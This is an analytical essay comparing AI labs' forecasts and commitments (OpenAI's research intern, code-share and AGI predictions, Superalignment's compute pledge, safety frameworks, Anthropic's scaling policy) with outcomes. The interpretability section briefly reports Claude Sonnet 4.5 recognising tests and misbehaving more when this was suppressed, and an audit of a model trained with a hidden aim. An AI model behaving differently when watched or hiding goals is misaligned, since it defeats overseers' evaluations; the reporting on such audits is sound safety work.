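On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI's executives had described the intern several times before it was due, so outsiders can compare what the company first said it would build with what it later said it had built.

### What counted as a research intern

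In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said that OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers". The interns would do this by using a large amount of computing power, and in a post the next day Altman mentioned "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the processors that run AI models. These descriptions covered the intern's effect and scale, but not the tasks it should be able to do.

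In March 2026, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that people would be able to give the intern tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. At about the same time, a podcast interviewer asked him how he would know that OpenAI had succeeded. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern might test one particular idea for improving a model. He didn't expect any system that year to succeed if someone just told it to "go improve model capability".

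In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The goal became narrower between October 2025 and September 2026, but most of the narrowing happened in public, six months before the deadline. The few days and the specific tasks both come from Pachocki's interviews in March. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fitted the definition to what it had built by September, but doesn't rule it out, because Pachocki also said in March that the company was on track and already had "the pieces".

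The September definition left out the requirement that the intern speed up OpenAI's researchers. A system can complete long tasks without saving anyone time, for instance if checking its work takes people as long as doing the task themselves. OpenAI did discuss speed in September, but as an impression shared by many of its staff, and it warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures. The definition also has no pass rate, so a system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten.

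### The evidence for the intern

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. But eight hours spent on a dead end also count as a full agent-workday, and *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover.

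Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November with estimates of how often agents finished without any help.

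| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents may not have improved as much as these figures suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them. Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

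All these tasks are also shorter than "a few days". In October, the success rate was about a quarter lower in the longer band than in the shorter one. If it kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of task length, agents would finish about 27% of tasks lasting one to two working days and 20% of those lasting two to four. This rough extrapolation from two numbers suggests that an agent working alone would usually fail at the longest tasks in OpenAI's definition.

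Human interns need help too, and OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgement.

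On this evidence, OpenAI had a system in September that did useful but limited work under supervision, as an intern would. The evidence that it could handle tasks lasting several days is much weaker.

### Who graded the result

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. That doesn't make the grade wrong, but the grade depended heavily on the choice of measure. Anthropic, for example, estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If OpenAI had promised in 2025 that agents would lead half of its research, a figure near 26% would have been a clear miss.

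METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's September post reported no comparable assessment of the intern.

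Such checks may also become harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### The goal for March 2028

OpenAI's larger goal is still open, but its wording has changed. In the livestream, Pachocki described "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", and Altman called it a "true" one. In September 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". The supervision may be a safety measure rather than a lower standard, and Pachocki had said in March that people would still set the goals. But the new wording also covers a system that needs supervision because it gets stuck, which is very different from one that needs it because it might be dangerous.

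Descriptions of the researcher's scope vary too. The Decoder reported plans for a system that could independently work on complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. OpenAI's September post mentioned only progress on deep learning and alignment. Altman had said in the livestream that an automated researcher was a more useful goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do, because OpenAI could define what an automated researcher was. But the September post gave no test for whether a system qualified as one.

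### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all the code. Only the first statement is a forecast. The second describes a possibility, but a photo caption in Fortune (2025) presented it as a prediction that AI would be writing all code a year later.

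Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all software, he was clearly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Those figures are far below 90%, though a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, interpreted Amodei's forecast more generously in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, treating it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Even so, Redwood concluded seven months after the forecast that it probably hadn't come true.

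Anthropic may have reached 90% soon afterwards. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If so, the forecast came true about four months late at Anthropic. But Cherny may have been generalising from his own work, since he had stopped writing code by hand. Favaro and Clark were more cautious in June, putting the figure at over 80%.

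John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put Amodei's forecast in his calendar a year ahead, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right but had mainly oversimplified. That seems fair, since Amodei missed his date however the forecast is read, but was right that the share would rise very quickly.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster a company is moving. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, or write minor tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Google DeepMind examined its own pace in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month,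 the lab's chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October findings are better evidence because they included measurements.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI overall had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is small for a prediction about a decade-long trend. But even one year is twice the upper end of his three-to-six-month forecast, so almost any forecast that short would count as correct if critics allowed the same margin.

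### Dates for general AI

Within five months, Anthropic's most ambitious date for powerful AI went from being the earliest plausible date to the expected one. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might also take much longer. In March 2025, when Anthropic announced the AI policy recommendations it had sent to the US government, it cited the essay and said that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027".

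Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use a computer as a person does, and can work alone for hours, days or even weeks. As of December 2026, the forecast period has not ended. AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, so part of the description has come true. But Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research in August, and that share would probably have been much higher if Anthropic had had such a system then.

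Elon Musk has missed his predicted dates more often. In July 2020, he told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024, he posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027, which is at least a year later than he had predicted in 2024.

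Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead moved his forecast for AGI earlier. In March 2025, he expected it in five to ten years (2030 to 2035). By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and said he was "updating nearer and nearer".

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for 15 years. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged, at "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". A log-normal distribution has a long tail on the late side, so its mean is later than its most likely value. Counting in years from 2011, with μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, Legg's figures imply

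mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 17

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 14

Solving these gives a σ of about 0.36 and a median, exp(μ), of about 16 years, which falls in 2027. Under this distribution, the chance of human-level AGI by the end of 2026 was about 43%, so its absence now does not show that Legg's forecast was wrong.

To keep the date, however, Legg has had to raise the probability he gives it. Under his 2011 distribution, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives during 2027 is about 13%. But in November 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Minimal AGI can do the mental work that people typically can, which may be an easier standard than he had in mind in 2011. Still, most of the difference probably reflects what he has learned since. Because Legg stated probabilities both times, outsiders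 can see how much his view has changed.

### Discoveries that came early

OpenAI has also made forecasts that were too cautious. In the livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. Nine days later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) scaled down the first forecast but expressed more confidence in both. The company expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

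The significant discoveries came in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science for more than 20 years. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The remaining results still went far beyond very small discoveries.

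The forecast for 2028 wasn't strictly wrong, since being confident of an ability by a certain year doesn't rule out its coming sooner, but a reader who planned around it would have been surprised. OpenAI may have had reasons to be modest, since it had just promised an AI researcher and had less need to make bold claims about discoveries. It may also not have known how soon they would come. Asked in the livestream how far ahead the lab's internal models were, Pachocki said that OpenAI expected rapid progress but hadn't been "withholding something extremely crazy".

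### The dates side by side

The statements in the table come from frontier labs or their leaders. Each gives a time for a new capability, received wide attention, and is still available in its original wording.

| Speaker and date | Original words | Type | Due | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Forecast | No single date | Open | – |
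| Musk, July 2020 | "vastly smarter than humans" | Forecast | July 2025 | Missed | Hassabis and Legg, by implication |
| Musk, March 2024 | "smarter than any single human next year" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Missed | Hassabis and Legg, by implication |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90% of the code" | Forecast | September 2025 | Missed | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | Possibility | March 2026 | Missed overall, close at Anthropic | Daring Fireball |
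| Anthropic, March 2025 | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast | Early 2027 | Open | – |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | "five to 10 years" | Forecast | 2030 to 2035 | Open | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "quite capable AI research interns" | Target | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "fully automated AI researcher" | Target | March 2028 | Open | – |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "very small discoveries" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Exceeded | Computer-checked proofs |
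| OpenAI, November 2025 | "more significant discoveries" | Forecast | 2028 or later | Early | Computer-checked proofs |

Seven of the eleven predictions in the table have a result. Four were wrong, and three came true on time or early. These counts don't give a success rate for the industry because famous predictions are a biased sample. Critics like Gruber remember the ones that sound foolish, while companies publicise the goals they have met. The seven results also come from only three forecasters. Musk and Amodei made the four failed predictions, and OpenAI made the three successful ones.

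OpenAI's successful forecasts are evidence that labs don't always promise too much too soon. They involved a supervised assistant, which the company could define for itself, and mathematical discoveries, which a model can make without anyone else adopting it. The failed predictions were about AI overtaking people in general or taking over a whole occupation within months. The slowest part of Amodei's forecast was probably the spread of AI through other companies, over which Anthropic had little control.

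### Forecasters who run no lab

People with no product to sell have made large errors in the other direction, expecting progress to be slower than it was. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance on average, and AI specialists 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

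The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. On this question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single miss proves little, but both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off than the specialists on all three.

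Part of the reason is that the trend changed after forecasters made their predictions. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. At that pace, progress expected to take 24 months would take less than 13. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The acceleration came well before agents were writing most of the labs' code, so automated research can't have caused it.

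Independent forecasters can also predict capabilities too early. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and soon automates AI research. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and in November 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. Early in 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become about 35, ending in roughly March 2028. That spring, after rapid gains in AI coding, the group moved its estimates earlier again.

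Kokotajlo's group changed its dates in both directions within about a year. OpenAI had the same news but kept its date for an automated researcher at March 2028 from October 2025 to September 2026. That date is a target used for planning, so it didn't have to change, but it may no longer be close to what OpenAI's own researchers expect.

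## How AI labs' dates for safety work have held up

In July 2023, OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI also promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the same four years.

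OpenAI's research goal was a target, because no company can guarantee a scientific breakthrough. But its promise of computing power was a commitment it could choose to keep, since it already had the processors or had ordered them.

### Superalignment's four-year target

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and "not guaranteed to succeed", but said it was optimistic. Soon afterwards, Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team had wanted an ambitious deadline "that we still think we could actually meet". He also thought the approach was "pretty likely" to work, which isn't quite a forecast of meeting the deadline, because the approach could work but take longer.

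A listener asked whether Leike chose four years because he expected human-level AI by then. He replied that nobody knew how much time there was, and that four years was a middle ground. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview, he added that the team wanted a result it could still use if AI advanced very fast. The date was therefore based largely on when the world might need a solution, and only partly on how long the research would take.

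Leike then worked backwards from July 2027. He wanted the team to have mostly finished an automated alignment researcher by July 2026. This AI system would be about as good at alignment research as a person and would help with the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. By July 2025, he wanted the team to know which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering.

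These milestones depended on other people's progress, since Leike's team was not building the underlying models. Leike said that if the models weren't good enough in time, the project might take longer "but for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. His explanation may partly apply, since OpenAI now hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after it meant to have solved superintelligence alignment. But the problem has not become less urgent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

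OpenAI set a demanding test of success in a footnote to the 2023 announcement, which said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. OpenAI therefore needed outside agreement to declare this goal met, whereas it assessed its research intern itself. Leike told AXRP that independent checks mattered because it was "so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things" that you have an incentive to believe.

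With seven months left, OpenAI looks very unlikely to pass that test. Christiano cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that expected to know how to control superintelligence by July 2027 would have less need for such limits, although the proposal is also meant to protect people's freedom and so doesn't amount to an admission that the alignment goal will fail.

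When AXRP's interviewer asked what would happen if the team missed its goal, Leike said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He left OpenAI less than a year later, so others will have to decide whether to tell the public.

### The 20% pledge

Zvi Mowshowitz was deeply sceptical that the research plan would work, but in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* he called the promise of computing power "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". Leike told 80,000 Hours that the promise showed OpenAI was serious, since nobody had forced the company to make it.

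In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the team expected. Researchers could ask for extra processors between budgets, but managers routinely rejected this team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

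The six people spoke anonymously, but Leike's public account was similar. He wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days, but the sixth said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

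It is harder to say whether OpenAI had already broken its promise, because nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Measured against what the processors OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do in a year, OpenAI would have had to give the team about 17% by mid-May 2024 if the promise meant 20% each year, about 4% if it meant 5% a year, and 1% or 2% if most of the total was to come in the fourth year.

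Leike had also said that the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". OpenAI could therefore count alignment work done elsewhere in the company, and it could claim until July 2027 that the rest was still to come. By then, keeping the promise may take only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. If that power tripled every year after July 2023, 20% of the original amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

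The refused requests are better evidence of a broken promise than the missing 20%, because a company that meant to deliver most of the computing power later would have had little reason to keep refusing it to researchers who were ready to use it. The announcement of the promise was also partly a job advertisement, so anyone who joined the team because of it has a stronger complaint than the general public.

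Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. OpenAI said it preferred this to keeping the researchers isolated. Holmes took the argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but noted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Spreading alignment researchers across the company could well make their work more useful, but it also left no team with a claim to the 20%, so nobody at OpenAI had the job of noticing if it didn't arrive. OpenAI had quickly abandoned the team it had publicly relied on, rather than escalating its commitment.

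### Safety frameworks due in Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, or 60% of those that had promised one. The 12 included nearly all the best-known frontier model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu were among those missing from the list.

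Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so these three of the 12 were hardly a test of the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. The students in the planning-fallacy research similarly finished just before their external deadlines.

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models that it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. That date passed without an announcement. The final framework appeared on 20 August, a slip of 102 days, so the revision took more than twice as long as xAI had planned. The Paris date came from governments and fell on the same day for all the companies, whereas xAI had chosen the May date itself and no event depended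 on it.

Google DeepMind set a date for using its safety framework as well as publishing it. In May 2024, it said that it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. On 4 February 2025, it published a new version and said that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, so by its own account it was on time.

Outsiders found it harder to check whether a company had run its safety tests on time than whether it had published a document. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about three weeks to publish a safety document for it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul AI summit. Google DeepMind may have carried out all the tests its framework required before the release, but people outside the company had to wait to see any results.

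### Reading a model's workings by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside an AI model instead of judging it only by what it does. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability methods to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

Amodei also made a forecast in the essay, saying he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that powerful AI would come first, possibly in 2026 or 2027. The earlier target therefore reflected when Anthropic might need the methods, much as Superalignment's deadline had. The target of detecting most problems may be easier to meet than the standard in Amodei's forecast, so the two dates don't necessarily conflict. But readers who saw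 only the target would probably have thought he was more optimistic than he was.

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the goal is due either within weeks or in about a year. Anthropic has made progress towards it. In September 2025, it used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The finding was useful, but it is far from showing that the methods catch most problems.

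It is hard to test whether a method finds most of a model's problems, because researchers would need to know how many there are. They can plant problems in a model and see how many a separate team finds. Anthropic did this before Amodei's essay with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim, and three of the four teams discovered the aim. But planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

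Pachocki, writing about OpenAI's models in September 2026, still described AI as an "intellect we don't fully understand". In 2023, Leike had told AXRP that his greatest worry was not knowing how well aligned AI systems were. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a model, while experts who weren't sure it was safe kept asking for another week. Without a reliable measurement, they couldn't know when they had done enough.

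### Scoring companies against their promises

A few researchers have scored many companies against the same list of criteria, rather than relying on famous cases. The largest such study concerns eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024, on topics such as safety testing, security and public reporting.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

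The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, scored 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspected that the early signatories' usual practices were closer to what the White House wanted.

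All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Their other figures support 17%. They scored 16 companies on three indicators each, or 48 in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. Eleven companies met none, and the remaining two must have met one each, since they scored above zero but below the leaders. Together, the companies met eight of the 48 indicators, or 17%.

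The scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other scores were too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because none of their models produced any. OpenAI got credit for advancing AI safety research in the year it disbanded the Superalignment team, because a yes-or-no score can't show whether a company is doing more or less than before.

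The study also can't show how punctual the companies were, because they had promised to act immediately and most of the commitments had no natural end. It doesn't show whether signing changed anything either, since that would require comparing each company's behaviour with what it would have done without signing.

*MIT Technology Review* had tried a different method in 2024, asking the first seven companies what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more evidence of technical steps such as safety testing than of information sharing or public reporting. This method can uncover unpublished work, but it relies on companies to describe their own conduct.

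SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the quality of the 12 safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The low scores show how little a company had to write to meet the Paris deadline, but they aren't evidence that companies broke their word, because none had promised to meet SaferAI's criteria.

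### Documents, resources and research results

Among the promises described here, companies have met deadlines for documents most often.

| Promise | Type | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies: publish a safety framework | Document | February 2025 | 12 published by March 2025 |
| xAI: publish a revised framework | Document | May 2025 | 102 days late |
| Google DeepMind: implement its framework | Company process | Early 2025 | Met, by its own account |
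| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power | Resources | July 2027 | Far short in May 2024, according to Fortune's sources |
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment | Research result | July 2027 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Anthropic: detect most model problems | Research result | 2027 | Open |

The table includes only one resource pledge, and neither research date has passed, so nobody can calculate reliable success rates from it. But there are good reasons to expect companies to keep promises to publish documents most often. A few employees can write a document in weeks, and if time runs short they can publish a draft or leave out the difficult parts. Everyone can see whether it exists, and a company that hasn't published one looks bad beside rivals that have. Even so, eight of the 20 companies were missing from METR's count.

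A company also controls whether it keeps a resource pledge, but it has to make the same choice repeatedly. OpenAI would have had to favour Superalignment over its products in every quarterly budget for four years. Each refusal to give the team computing power was a small decision that outsiders couldn't see, and the pledge was too vague for any single refusal to clearly break it. OpenAI could have made the pledge much harder to break by publishing how many processor-hours it owed each quarter and how many it had delivered.

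Research results depend on discoveries, so a lab can spend everything it promised and still miss the date. Both labs also chose their research dates partly according to when powerful AI might arrive. This makes sense for safety work, because a solution that comes after the danger may be useless, but the date may then be much earlier than the researchers' best estimate of when they will finish. A team that lacks the computing power it was promised is also less likely to meet its target. If OpenAI misses Superalignment's July 2027 goal, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the failure came from the difficulty of the problem and how much from the lack of computing power.

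### The White House accord

The newest safety deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed it with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations.

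The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. They agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
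| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those safeguards into force | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance | January 2027 |

Most of these are commitments, but the board meeting is only a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". The caution is odd, because a company has more control over when its directors meet than over most of its safety work.

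The companies will probably meet most of these deadlines. The tasks are to write documents, appoint people and hold a meeting, and the first three deadlines came only four weeks after the companies agreed to them. Some companies have already done much of the work. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards. If the White House accepts such assessors as auditors, OpenAI met the deadline on auditors about six weeks early, without having to change its plans.

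SpaceX may have more to do on safety deadlines at xAI, whose record consists mainly of a draft framework and a late revision. Wang and colleagues did not score xAI.

Meeting the deadlines will show only that the companies have begun. The December roadmap will be a list of future dates, and the companies can write their own minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor were still negotiating access to its models the following summer.

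Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making voluntary commitments say in advance what evidence would show that they had kept them. They also suggested that each company publish a report six months later on what it had done, including whether the commitments had changed its behaviour. For the companies that signed the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

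## Capability thresholds that trigger safety obligations

An if-then commitment has no fixed date, but it still depends on a forecast that the safeguards will be ready before the dangerous capability arrives. If that forecast is wrong, the lab has to pause until the safeguards are ready or break its promise.

Someone also has to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Experts can disagree about that in good faith, whereas nobody can dispute that a date such as March 2028 has arrived. A lab whose safeguards aren't ready has a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold.

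Both problems appear in the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic as the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic already had, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

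Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build more capable models before it could meet the matching safety level. Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

The first version also included a margin for forecasting errors. Anthropic's tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still short of a threshold by a factor of six in effective compute, a measure that combines processing power with the efficiency of training methods. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure that Anthropic uses as an example in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The margin would then last

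ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, so that effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would last only five months. Safeguards that take a year to build would be late in both cases, unless the lab started on them before its tests raised the alarm.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late. The new version of the policy required tests every six months instead of every three, or whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.

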